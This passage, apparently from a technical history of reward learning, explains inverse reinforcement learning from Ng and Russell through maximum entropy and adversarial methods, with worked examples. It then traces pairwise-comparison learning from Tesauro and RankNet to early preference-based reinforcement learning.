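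A reward function makes the expert's policy optimal if and only if it satisfies these conditions. Each condition is linear in the rewards, so the reward functions that satisfy all of them form a region with flat sides, which *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes as a convex polytope.

A two-state example shows how large this region is. Suppose an agent can move to A or B from either state, and the expert always moves to B. The expert's action leads to B and the alternative leads to A, so the inequality becomes V(B) ≥ V(A). Wherever the expert starts, every later step is in B, so the two values differ only by the first reward, and V(B) − V(A) = R(B) − R(A). Any reward with R(B) ≥ R(A) therefore fits, including 0 for A and 1 for B, 0 and 1,000, or −5 and −4.

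A reward of 0 in both states also fits. If every state has the same reward c, every policy has the same return, so every policy is optimal. Each state then has the value c/(1 − γ), so the two averages in the inequality are equal and their difference is zero. A constant reward therefore fits any expert, for any number of states.

Watching the expert for longer doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because the observer already knows everything the expert would do. The ambiguity is worse than in the Bradley-Terry model, which leaves only an added constant undetermined. An expert who never makes a mistake shows which of two states is at least as good as the other, but not how much better it is. A survey of optimisation methods, *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), still calls identifiability central to this kind of inference.

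### Choosing one of them

Ng and Russell added their own criteria for choosing among the rewards that fit. They looked for the reward that gave the largest margin between the expert's action and the next-best action, summed over all states. They capped the size of the rewards, because otherwise multiplying them all by ten would widen the margin. They also subtracted a penalty, λ times the total size of the rewards, which favours solutions that are zero in most states. The result is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently.

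In the two-state example, with a cap of 1, the program maximises

2(R(B) − R(A)) − λ(|R(A)| + |R(B)|).

For any positive λ below 2, the answer is R(A) = −1 and R(B) = 1. Above 2, both rewards are zero. A's reward is negative because the method prefers a wide margin, and the cap sets its size. The expert's behaviour doesn't imply any dislike of A. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) presents a method for learning from demonstrations and human feedback. It deals with the zero reward in a similar way, by maximising the gap between the expert and a deliberately poor policy, such as one that acts at random.

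Many problems have too many states to give each its own reward. For these, Ng and Russell made the reward a weighted sum of features, such as a car's speed or its distance from the kerb, and checked the inequality at a sample of states. Since there might be no weights that satisfied the inequality in every case, they allowed violations but counted them double.

They also had an algorithm for an observer who has seen only some trajectories, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) explains clearly. The algorithm starts with a random policy and looks for feature weights that maximise the expert's average return relative to that policy's. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then finds the best policy for those weights. This policy is added to the list that the expert must outperform, and the process repeats.

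Class slides on *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* summarise its experiments. In a 5-by-5 grid, the agent started in one corner and earned a reward of 1 in the opposite corner, and each move had a 30 per cent chance of being random. Raising λ made the recovered reward simpler. In the "mountain car" experiments, which used a car in a valley, the algorithm had to build the reward from 26 bell-shaped functions. The goal was at the top of the hill in one version and at the bottom of the valley in another.

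In the test of the trajectory algorithm, the agent moved around a continuous square and the observer saw 5,000 runs of 30 steps for each policy. The best policy for the recovered reward differed from the true best policy 3 to 10 per cent of the time, but earned about as much of the true reward. The conditions were favourable because the experts were simulated and optimal, and because the true reward in the small grid was zero everywhere but one square, which is the kind of solution the penalty favours.

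### Rewards that no optimal expert can tell apart

Some of the ambiguity remains even if the observer can watch the expert in any environment. This follows from a theorem that Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) while studying reward shaping, in which an engineer adds small bonuses to help an agent learn faster.

Bonuses meant to guide a program can encourage the wrong behaviour. University of Edinburgh lecture slides give the example of a board game in which the program earns 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The engineer adds bonuses of 0.1 for capturing a pawn, 0.2 for a bishop and 0.5 for a queen. The program can then earn more by delaying a certain win to capture more pawns.

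Ng and colleagues showed how to avoid this. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pay the following bonus for each move from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a trajectory that starts in s₀, the discounted bonuses are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. Each positive term cancels the next negative one. Over an endless trajectory with bounded potentials, the total is −Φ(s₀), which the agent can't affect, so the best policy stays the same. In the board game, a bonus of this form would cancel the rewards for captured pieces when the game ended. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the rewards, apart from multiplying them all by a positive number or adding a constant, can make the wrong policy optimal in some environment.

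The theorem lets an engineer change a reward without changing the best policy, but it also means that an expert's optimal behaviour can't show whether the expert is following the original reward or a shaped one. In the two-state example, suppose the rewards are 0 in A and 1 in B, the discount factor is 0.9, and the potentials are 0 and 10. After shaping, the reward is 9 for moving from A to B, 0 for staying in B, −9 for leaving B, and 0 for staying in A. The best policy is still to go to B and stay there, but someone who took the shaped rewards for the expert's wishes would wrongly conclude that the expert enjoys arriving at B and gets nothing from being there. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem by describing the full set of changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

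Shaping does no harm to someone who only wants a good policy, but uncertainty about the size of the gap between R(B) and R(A) can. Suppose moving from A to B now carries a penalty of 20, in the same units as the reward. With γ = 0.9, being in B rather than A from the next step onwards is worth nine times the gap. An agent trained with a gap of 1 would stay in A, while one trained with a gap of 1,000 would move to B, even though both rewards explained the original behaviour perfectly.

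One remedy is to watch the expert in more than one environment. In the same example, an expert who pays the toll must have a gap of at least 20/9, or about 2.2. Later researchers found that combining behaviour from several tasks reduces the ambiguity. Another remedy is to assume that the expert's choices are noisy, as IRL researchers began to do in 2007, so that the frequency of mistakes can help infer the gaps. Even then, a complete record of the action probabilities does not fully determine the reward. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for the reward that still contains a freely chosen number for each state at each time, which enters the reward in the same way as a potential.

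### Matching the expert without finding the reward

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to get a good policy without identifying the correct reward. They wanted to teach a machine to drive, and said they could drive competently themselves but didn't believe they could write down a reward for "driving well".

Abbeel and Ng assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w·φ(s). The features might indicate whether the car has just hit something or which lane it is in, and the unknown weights w give the importance of each. The discounted sum of rewards along a trajectory is then the weighted sum of its discounted feature totals. Abbeel and Ng called the average of these totals over a policy's trajectories the policy's *feature expectations*, μ, so the policy's expected return is w·μ.

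The guarantee follows from this in one line. If the learner's feature expectations are within a distance ε of the expert's, then

|w·μ(learner) − w·μ(expert)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(learner) − μ(expert)‖ ≤ ε

for any weights of length at most 1. Suppose there are two features, and the expert's totals are 6.0 and 0.0 while the learner's are 5.9 and 0.1. The distance between them is 0.14, so the learner's return is within 0.14 of the expert's whatever the expert cares about, as long as it is some combination of those two features. The learner doesn't need to know the weights, and Abbeel and Ng stressed that their algorithm need not recover them.

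To find such a policy, they used a loop like Ng and Russell's. The algorithm picks the weights that give the expert the widest margin over every policy found so far, trains a new policy on those weights, and stops when no weights give the expert a margin above ε. The designer can then inspect the resulting policies and pick one, or the algorithm can choose one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average features as close as possible to the expert's.

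Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop always ends, and that the number of demonstrations it needs depends on the number of features but not the number of states. With 15 features and a discount factor of 0.9, their bound for coming within a tenth of the largest possible return with 95 per cent confidence is about 19,000 demonstrations, far more than the method needed in practice. On a 128-by-128 grid with rewards in a few large regions, a handful of demonstrations brought the learner close to the expert. A learner that copied the expert's action in familiar states and acted at random elsewhere needed far more.

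In the driving experiment, one of the researchers demonstrated each of five styles once, for two minutes. The simulated car travelled at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic, and could only choose a lane or drive off the road on either side. The 15 features recorded its lane and the distance to the nearest car in that lane. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds. The collision figures below are shares of driving time.

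| Style demonstrated | Collisions, expert | Collisions, learner | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 0.117 | 0.133 | 0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.106 |
| Off the road on the right, returning to hit cars | 0.060 | 0.057 | 0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 0.060 | 0.054 | 0.009 |

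Abbeel and Ng had no true reward to score the learner against, so they judged it by eye and reported that it reproduced every style. The weights on collisions are positive for the drivers who aimed at other cars, negative for those who avoided them, and close to zero for the one who ignored them.

Other weights are harder to interpret. The middle-lane driver aimed only to stay in that lane, yet the algorithm gave the right lane a weight of −0.51 and the left lane −0.28. The demonstration gave no evidence that the driver disliked the right lane more. Any weights that favoured the middle lane strongly enough would have produced the same driving, and the theory does not guarantee which of them the algorithm will find.

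The guarantee also depends on the features. If they omit part of the true reward, the learner can fall short of the expert by an amount that grows with the size of the omission. Abbeel and Ng left open how to construct features automatically and how to handle rewards that are not linear in the features.

### Margins for whole routes

In 2006 Nathan Ratliff, Andrew Bagnell and Martin Zinkevich published maximum-margin planning, which learns the costs that a route planner should use. The demonstrated route must have a lower cost than every alternative, by a margin that grows with how much the alternative differs from the demonstration. The planner finds the alternative that most violates this rule, so the algorithm doesn't have to list every possible route. *Inverse Optimal Control* (Bagnell, 2015) shows how two styles of demonstration produce two different cost maps, and the planner then follows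 the matching style.

The method has trouble with imperfect experts. If an expert takes a pointless detour, there may be no sensible costs that make the detour better than every alternative, let alone better by a margin.

### What later reward learning could use

Copying an expert's actions would have been simpler than inferring a reward. Abbeel and Ng learned a reward instead because reinforcement learning treats it as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". A driver's exact path is useless on another day, when the traffic is different, but a reward for keeping clear of other cars still applies. The toll example shows the limits of this argument, since a reward that fits in one place can lead to bad decisions in another. Separating the reward from the policy is still useful because an engineer can fit the reward with one algorithm, optimise it with another,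 and improve either without changing the other. RLHF also separates the reward model from the policy.

By 2000, IRL also had a loop of fitting a reward, training a policy on it and fitting again, well before Christiano and colleagues ran a similar loop with human comparisons. The resemblance alone doesn't show that they took it from IRL, and the two loops use new behaviour differently. In IRL, the algorithm assumes that the expert is at least as good as each new policy, so nobody has to look at the policy before the next round. In the later method, people watch clips of the new behaviour and say which is better. Abbeel and Ng did pick one policy for each style by inspection in their driving experiment, but the algorithm did not use those choices to improve the reward.

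## 2007 to 2016: treating the expert as noisy

Real recordings often contain imperfections that defeat maximum-margin planning. A taxi driver may miss a turning, or avoid a street because of roadworks missing from the researcher's map. Feature matching still works in such cases, but Ziebart, Maas and colleagues pointed out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) that the learner then has to mix several policies at random, and many different mixtures match equally well. From 2007, some IRL researchers modelled the expert as someone who usually picks good options and occasionally worse ones.

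### A setting for the expert's reliability

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the assumption that the expert is infallible. Write Q*(s, a) for the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. They assumed that the expert chooses a with probability

P(a in s) = e^(αQ*(s, a)) / (sum of e^(αQ*(s, b)) over all actions b).

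Researchers now call this Boltzmann-rational choice. The number α represents confidence in the expert. When α is 0, the expert acts at random, and when α is very large, the expert almost always takes the best action.

In the earlier two-state example, an expert who always moves to B shows only that B's reward is at least as high as A's. Suppose instead that the expert moves to B nine times in ten. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two actions differ in Q* by 0.9 times the gap between the rewards, so the best-fitting gap satisfies 0.9 × α × gap = ln 9, or α × gap ≈ 2.44. The expert's mistakes therefore make it possible to estimate the product of α and the gap, but not the gap alone. A gap of 2.44 with α = 1 predicts the same behaviour as a gap of 24.4 with α = 0.1. Scores from paired comparisons have the same limitation.

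Ramachandran and Amir started with a prior, a probability for each reward function before seeing any behaviour, and used the expert's actions to update it instead of looking for a single reward. An engineer can put background knowledge into the prior, for example that most states have a reward close to zero. They proved that if the expert is optimal and the observer knows the whole policy, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward under one prior of this kind. They also showed that a learner who is still uncertain about the reward should follow the policy that is optimal for the average reward. This policy has the smallest expected loss because a policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards.

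Their algorithm finds that average by taking a random walk through possible reward functions, solving the planning problem again whenever the best policy changes. They tested it on random environments of 10 to 1,000 states with two kinds of simulated expert. One had stopped learning before it reached the optimal policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method came closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's algorithm, and its policies lost less reward. Neither expert was built to follow the exponential rule, so this is some evidence that the rule can still work when experts are imperfect in other ways. However, the method has not scaled well. Gleave and Toyer (2022) write in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it had worked only in fairly simple environments such as small grids.

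### From feature matching to an exponential

Ziebart and colleagues reached a similar formula from a different starting point. Suppose three routes to an airport contain 2, 1 and 0 miles of motorway, and drivers average 1.575 motorway miles per trip. Feature matching requires the learner to choose routes with probabilities that give the same average. Probabilities of 0.7875, 0 and 0.2125 meet this requirement, but they imply that nobody takes the middle route, and the average gives no evidence for that.

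To choose among the possibilities, they used a principle that the physicist Edwin Jaynes had set out in 1957. It recommends the distribution with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Let f(τ) be the feature totals of trajectory τ and f̄ the average totals in the demonstrations. The problem is to maximise

−Σ P(τ) ln P(τ), subject to Σ P(τ) f(τ) = f̄ and Σ P(τ) = 1.

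The standard technique attaches a multiplier to each constraint, here θ for the features and λ for the total. Setting the derivative with respect to each P(τ) to zero gives

−ln P(τ) − 1 + θ·f(τ) + λ = 0,

and solving for P(τ) gives

P(τ) = e^(θ·f(τ)) / Z, where Z = Σ e^(θ·f(τ′)) over all trajectories τ′.

The expression θ·f(τ) is the return of the trajectory under a reward with feature weights θ. The multipliers were introduced only to enforce the matching, but they also serve as the reward weights, and each trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of its return. In the airport example, the matching weight is θ = 1, so the returns are 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Their entropy is 0.83, compared with 0.52 for the distribution that leaves out the middle route.

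The same weights also make the demonstrated trajectories as probable as possible under the formula. The gradient of the average log-likelihood, which shows how to adjust the weights, is

f̄ − Σ P(τ) f(τ),

the demonstrators' average feature totals minus the model's. At θ = 0 the model gives each route a third and averages 1 motorway mile, so the gradient is 0.575 and the weight rises. It stops at θ = 1, where the averages agree. As long as actions have certain outcomes, the likelihood has no false peaks where the search could get stuck. The features match at the solution, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee still holds.

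Ziebart and colleagues applied the exponential to whole trajectories, whereas Ramachandran and Amir applied it to one action at a time, and the two rules can give different probabilities. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them begin on the same road. The action-level rule gives each first road a probability of one half, so the routes get 50, 25 and 25 per cent. The trajectory-level rule gives each route a third. Ziebart and colleagues preferred their rule because the action-level rule does not always make the best route the most probable. But Debreu's objection about the two Beethoven recordings applies to the trajectory-level rule. If the two overlapping routes are nearly identical, a driver may well think of them as one option, and 50, 25 and 25 is then the better prediction.

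### Twenty-five taxi drivers

Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. Their map had over 300,000 road segments. They divided the records into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30 per cent as too short, too noisy or too circular. They trained the model on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested it on the other 7,403. Each route had 22 features, such as miles of interstate and the number of hard left turns. To save time, they limited the model to a set of reasonably good routes for each trip.

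The task was to predict a driver's route from its start and destination. The table compares the model with a planner that picks the fastest route, with maximum-margin planning, and with two ways of using the action-level rule.

| Method | Average share of distance predicted correctly | Trips with at least 90% predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
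| Action-level rule, most probable route | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Action-level rule, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum entropy did best on both measures, and the differences were statistically significant. But it beat the action-level rule by only about one percentage point in distance, so most of the improvement over the fastest route came from learning the drivers' costs with some model of noise, and less came from the choice between the two models. Maximum entropy also gives the probability of a route, which maximum-margin planning can't. These probabilities let Ziebart and colleagues estimate where a driver was heading from the first part of a trip.

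### When outcomes are random

On a road map, the driver's choice of turning determines which road comes next. For environments where chance also affects what happens next, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied the exponential of each trajectory's reward by the probability of its chance events. They offered this as an approximation for cases where randomness has little effect on behaviour.

Gleave and Toyer show how the approximation can fail, using an example simplified from Ziebart's thesis. An agent can take a safe path or a shortcut that ends at the goal or in disaster with equal probability. Suppose the safe path has a return of 2, and the shortcut has a return of 4 or −100. The weights are e² = 7.4 for the safe path, ½e⁴ = 27.3 for the successful shortcut and almost zero for the failed one. The model therefore predicts that the agent will complete the shortcut safely 79 per cent of the time.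 This is impossible, because even an agent that always took the shortcut would succeed only half the time. Someone who fitted a reward with this model could badly misread a cautious expert.

The cause is that a trajectory's entropy includes the randomness of the environment, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain outcomes. In 2010, Ziebart and others replaced it with causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices, given what the agent knows when making each one. The probability of an action becomes

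π(a in s) = e^(Q(s, a) − V(s)), where V(s) = ln Σ e^(Q(s, b)) over all actions b.

Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted average of V over the possible next states. The new method averages over chance events before taking the exponential, so the shortcut counts as −48 and the agent practically never takes it. When each action has only one possible outcome, the new method and the old one give the same result.

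Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, later derived the original formula more rigorously, by finding the distribution that matches the features while staying as close as possible to the environment's own dynamics. The formula's prediction about the shortcut stays the same. They also found that the published algorithms only approximate the averages that the gradient needs, which Ziebart confirmed to them. They found that calculating these averages exactly recovers rewards more accurately.

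### Closing one of the routes

Maximum entropy IRL applies Luce's choice rule to whole trajectories, and the Bradley-Terry model is the case of that rule with two options. In the airport example, if the city closes the third route, the relative odds of the other two stay the same, so the probability of the first becomes 0.665 / (0.665 + 0.245), or 0.731. This is σ(2 − 1), the Bradley-Terry probability for scores of 2 and 1. For any two trajectories with returns R(τ₁) and R(τ₂), Z cancels in the same way, which leaves σ(R(τ₁) − R(τ₂)) as the probability of choosing the first.

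A reward fitted to demonstrations therefore also predicts how the same person would answer comparisons, if the person is equally noisy at both tasks. This is a strong assumption, because someone who can barely keep a model helicopter in the air may still be an excellent judge of flying, and would need a different α for each task.

Comparisons are far easier to compute with than demonstrations. The model treats a demonstration as a choice from every possible trajectory, and Z is the sum of the exponentials of all their returns. With three turnings at each of 20 junctions, there are about 3.5 billion routes. Ziebart and colleagues avoided listing them by working backwards from the destination and combining the totals junction by junction, but this requires a complete map and a manageable number of states. For a comparison, the sum has two terms and requires no map. Demonstrations can be more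 practical to collect, because people often produce them anyway, as the taxi drivers did in their normal work, while someone has to take the time to answer each comparison.

IRL researchers of the period seem to have paid little attention to this link. Ramachandran and Amir mention a connection to preference elicitation in economics, but neither they nor Ziebart and colleagues cite Bradley, Terry or Luce. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015) and *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* by Ho and Ermon (2016), two later papers on IRL and neural networks, don't cite them either. The first even describes the exponential formula as giving the probability of "user preference" for a trajectory. The missing citations don't prove that the researchers were unaware of the link, but the papers suggest that the formula came from elsewhere.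 Ziebart and colleagues took it from Jaynes, and Ramachandran and Amir compared theirs to the Boltzmann distribution of physics and remarked that it was "easy to reason with".

### Neural-network rewards

Most of these methods still needed hand-chosen features. Wulfmeier and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a neural network that calculates each state's reward. The maximum entropy gradient made this straightforward. The gradient with respect to a state's reward is the number of times the expert visits that state minus the number the model predicts. Backpropagation then passes this difference back through the network to adjust its weights.

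They tested the method on simulated demonstrations in which 30 per cent of the actions were random. In one test, every cell of a grid was red or blue. A cell had a positive reward if exactly four cells in its 3-by-3 neighbourhood were blue, a negative reward if exactly five were, and no reward otherwise. A single cell's colour is little help in predicting the reward, so a weighted sum fails. The network recovered the pattern better than the three earlier methods they tried. On an easier benchmark, it only matched the best of them and needed more demonstrations. Gleave and Toyer note that the argument from feature matching no longer applies when the reward isn't linear, although maximising the likelihood still makes sense and seems to work.

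This method still had to solve the whole grid after every update, which is impossible for a robot arm with unknown dynamics. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimated Z from samples instead. If a policy produces M trajectories, each with probability density q(τ), then

Z ≈ (1/M) Σ e^(R(τ)) / q(τ),

where dividing by q corrects for trajectories that the policy produces too often. The estimate is most accurate when the policy already favours trajectories with high returns. Their algorithm therefore trains the policy and the reward together. The robot tries the current policy, the algorithm uses those attempts and the demonstrations to update the reward, and the policy then takes a small step towards higher reward. A cap on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, keeps each step small, partly so that the policy doesn't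 overfit to a poor early reward. The KL penalty in RLHF guards against a similar problem, but it measures the distance from the original model instead of from the previous step.

They tried this on a PR2 robot, with 25 to 30 human demonstrations for each task. The first task was to place a plate in a dish rack. Their hand-written cost function had produced a motion so rough that it cracked a plate. The robot succeeded every time with the learned cost function, and never with relative entropy IRL, an earlier sampling method that doesn't adapt its policy. In the second task, pouring almonds into a cup, the new method succeeded 85 per cent of the time and the earlier one 10 per cent. With a linear cost in place of the neural network, the robot always failed.

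The 85 per cent success rate was for the policy the robot learned alongside the reward. When Finn and colleagues trained a new policy from scratch on the learned reward for pouring, success fell to 34 per cent. The learned reward was accurate mainly near the behaviour the robot had tried during training. The drop weakens Abbeel and Ng's argument that a reward is the most transferable description of a task.

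Ho and Ermon looked for a way to learn a policy from an expert without first learning a reward. They proved that IRL followed by reinforcement learning amounts to matching how often the expert visits each combination of state and action. Their method does this matching directly, using a technique from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which had recently become popular for generating images. They train a network called the discriminator to distinguish the expert's actions from the policy's, and they train the policy to produce actions that the discriminator mistakes for the expert's. Direct preference optimization later did something similar with human comparisons, training the policy on them without first fitting a separate reward model.

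On nine simulated control tasks, the method almost always reached at least 70 per cent of the expert's performance. It matched the expert on a walking humanoid, where copying the expert's actions never passed 60 per cent. Copying needed less data, however, on a task of reaching for a target. The method leaves no usable reward at the end, because once the policy matches the expert perfectly, the best discriminator gives every action a probability of one half of being the expert's. *Calibrating Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) points out that Ho and Ermon were interested only in the policy and did not analyse the learned reward.

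A different discriminator keeps the reward. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, proved that guided cost learning is equivalent to a GAN whose discriminator has the form

D(τ) = σ(R(τ) − ln Z − ln q(τ)).

This is the probability that trajectory τ came from the expert rather than the policy. As in Bradley-Terry, it is a logistic function of a difference, but here the difference is between a trajectory's return and a threshold that depends on how often the policy produces that trajectory. Even when D is one half everywhere, R still differs between trajectories, so an engineer can recover it.

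The paper also connects the two fields through Paul Christiano, one of its two joint first authors, who was lead author on *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* a year later. Christiano therefore already knew the exponential model of trajectories and had worked on an algorithm that trains a reward and a policy in alternation. But the 2016 paper is about learning from demonstrations, and the 2017 paper credits Bradley and Terry for the loss on comparisons.

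## 1989 to 2016: comparisons replace demonstrations in machine learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) needs someone who can demonstrate the task. No one can demonstrate how a single robot in a swarm should act, for example, but an observer can often say which of two attempts went better. From 2006, some researchers adapted IRL to learn from such comparisons. Engineers elsewhere in machine learning had been training neural networks on comparisons since the late 1980s.

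### Backgammon moves and web pages

A roll of the dice in backgammon usually allows around twenty moves, and an expert picks one. In *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training* (1989), Gerald Tesauro trained a neural network to judge which of two positions was better, one reached by the expert's move and the other by a move the expert had passed over. He also showed that building the network from two identical halves keeps its rankings consistent. Each half scores one position, and the output unit passes the difference between the scores through an S-shaped curve, a layout that reward models share. After training, one half is enough to score any position.

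Tesauro derived his comparisons from demonstrations. He took each recorded move as evidence that the expert preferred it to the alternatives, so nobody judged the pairs one by one.

RankNet, which Chris Burges and colleagues at Microsoft published in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent* (2005), is closer still to the modern method. It scores web pages for a search query. Human judges had graded pages for relevance, and the researchers turned the grades into pairs. If d is the score of the first page minus the score of the second, and P is the target probability that the first is more relevant, the loss for the pair is

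loss = −P ln σ(d) − (1 − P) ln σ(−d).

When P is 1, the second term disappears and −ln σ(d) remains. This is the reward-model loss, applied to web pages instead of a chatbot's answers. Setting P to one half records a tie, and the loss is smallest when the two scores are equal.

The second step of RLHF, fitting a neural network to pairwise comparisons with a logistic loss, therefore existed by 2005. RankNet had no equivalent of the third step, training a system to produce outputs that score well, because search engines used the scores to sort pages that already existed.

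### Choosing what to ask

Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani used the normal curve instead in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2005). A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, which typically assumes that similar inputs have similar values. Chu and Ghahramani gave each item x an unknown value f(x) and turned differences in value into choice probabilities as Thurstone's Case V does. Because f depends on the item's features, it can score items that nobody has compared. A Gaussian process also gives the uncertainty of each score, which can help in choosing which comparison to ask for next.

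Eric Brochu, Nando de Freitas and Abhijeet Ghosh used it for this purpose in 2007. Their users wanted a computer-generated image to have a particular look but could not say which software settings would produce it. The program showed them images, and they said which they preferred. To choose the next image, the program calculated each candidate's expected improvement, the average amount by which it would beat the best image so far, counting any shortfall as zero.

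This rule favours uncertain candidates. Suppose one candidate's value is expected to be 0.1 below the current best, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and another's is expected to be 0.5 below, with a standard deviation of 1. The first has an expected improvement of 0.008 and the second has 0.198. The second has a lower expected value, but it has a real chance of being much better than the current best, and trying it requires showing only one more candidate.

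Brochu and colleagues wanted to find a good image quickly, so they didn't need an accurate score for every bad one. In later work on animation, Brochu found that a few dozen answers were too few to tune the Gaussian process's own parameters, such as the one that controls how quickly values change as the settings change.

### An evaluator in place of the expert

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Evaluation* (Da Silva, Costa and Lima, 2006) brought comparisons into IRL. It started from Russell's 1998 statement of the problem but changed the learner's observations to relative evaluations of pairs of behaviours. From these, the learner has to find the evaluator's utility function. The evaluator only has to say which of two behaviours is better, and may be unable to perform the task or write down a reward.

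As in Abbeel and Ng's work, the reward is a weighted sum of features, and each policy has feature expectations μ. The evaluator compares two policies by their feature expectations and answers 1, −1 or 0, for a preference either way or a tie. An answer in favour of the first policy becomes a linear constraint on the weights:

w · (μ₁ − μ₂) > 0.

Unlike Ng and Russell's constraints, which always involve the expert's policy, these can relate any two policies, including two bad ones.

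Suppose a robot can leave a building in five steps without using a door, or in three steps through one door. The evaluator's preference between the routes shows whether they consider using one door worse than taking two extra steps. Anything that both routes share, such as a staircase, cancels out of the comparison.

All the weights in the experiment were penalties, and their sizes had to add up to 1, so with three features the possible weights form a triangle. The algorithm finds the best policy for each corner of the triangle, and the evaluator compares these policies in pairs. Each informative comparison cuts off part of the triangle along a straight line. The algorithm repeats this with the corners of the remaining shape and stops when the comparisons add no new constraints. Da Silva and colleagues proved that if some linear reward reproduces all the evaluator's judgments, any weights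 that remain at the end lead to a policy the evaluator considers optimal.

They tested the algorithm on three simulated rescue robots that had to carry victims out of a building. The features counted steps, doors and stairs, because doors and stairs can worsen an injured person's condition. The evaluator's penalties for steps, doors and stairs were 0.10, 0.15 and 0.75 under the first objective, and 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60 under the second. A door was therefore 1.5 times as bad as a step under the first objective and 3 times as bad under the second.

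| Robot | Abilities | Queries, first and second objective | Learned ratio of door penalty to step penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | Neither doors nor stairs | 3 and 3 | 1.0 and 1.0 |
| Puller | Pushes and pulls doors | 28 and 15 | 1.5 and 2.8 |
| Crawler | Pushes doors, climbs stairs | 15 and 10 | 1.6 and 3.8 |

The Walker needed only three queries because it can't use doors or stairs, so their penalties never affect what it does. Its learned weights stayed close to a third each, the middle of the triangle. The other two robots roughly recovered the ratio of the door penalty to the step penalty but got the stair penalty wrong. The Puller, for example, learned a stair penalty of 0.38 when the true one was 0.75. In the rooms where stairs mattered, every way out included stairs, so the size of their penalty didn't change the best policy. Comparisons had not removed the ambiguity of IRL,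 because the algorithm stopped making queries once it had found the best policy, when many rewards still fitted the answers.

Da Silva and colleagues then gave each robot the rewards that the others had learned. The Puller's rewards led all three robots to their best policies. The other two robots did worse with the Walker's rewards. The Crawler scored −0.793 under the second objective, when the best possible score was −0.681. Rewards learned from demonstrations had the same problem in the earlier toll example.

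The evaluator in these tests was a formula that compared exact averages and never made a mistake. A person watching a few runs would surely give some wrong answers, and because the method has no noise model, a single one could permanently rule out the part of the triangle that contains the true weights.

The paper has all the main elements of preference-based reinforcement learning, five years before the date Kaufmann and colleagues give for the field's start. But it seems to have had little influence. None of the papers by Akrour, Wilson and Wirth discussed below cites it, so the later researchers probably had the idea independently.

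### Three ideas of preference in 2011

The two groups that Kaufmann and colleagues credit published at the same machine-learning conference in 2011, but they compared different things. *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, 2011) compares actions. Its algorithm starts with a policy and a simulator. In a sample of situations, it tries each action once, then follows the current policy to the end, and ranks the actions by their outcomes. A method called label ranking then learns to predict this ranking in new situations. The new policy takes the action predicted to rank highest, and the process repeats.

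The comparisons in this method come from simulated outcomes, so no person has to answer questions. The method was meant to avoid arbitrary numbers. In a medical problem, for instance, ordinary reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward for the death of a patient. Any number is hard to defend, and it can affect the recommended treatment in ways that are difficult to trace. With comparisons, a doctor can rank survival above death without giving either a number. *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) generalised the idea to cases where some pairs of policies have no order. If one treatment shrinks the tumour and another leaves the patient feeling better, the two can be left unranked, which a numerical reward would not allow.

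In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) learned from demonstrations, not from comparisons as the title might suggest. They used "preference" as decision theorists do, to mean whatever utility lies behind a person's choices. IRL is then one of several ways to elicit preferences, as is asking questions. They left the problem of choosing those questions for later work.

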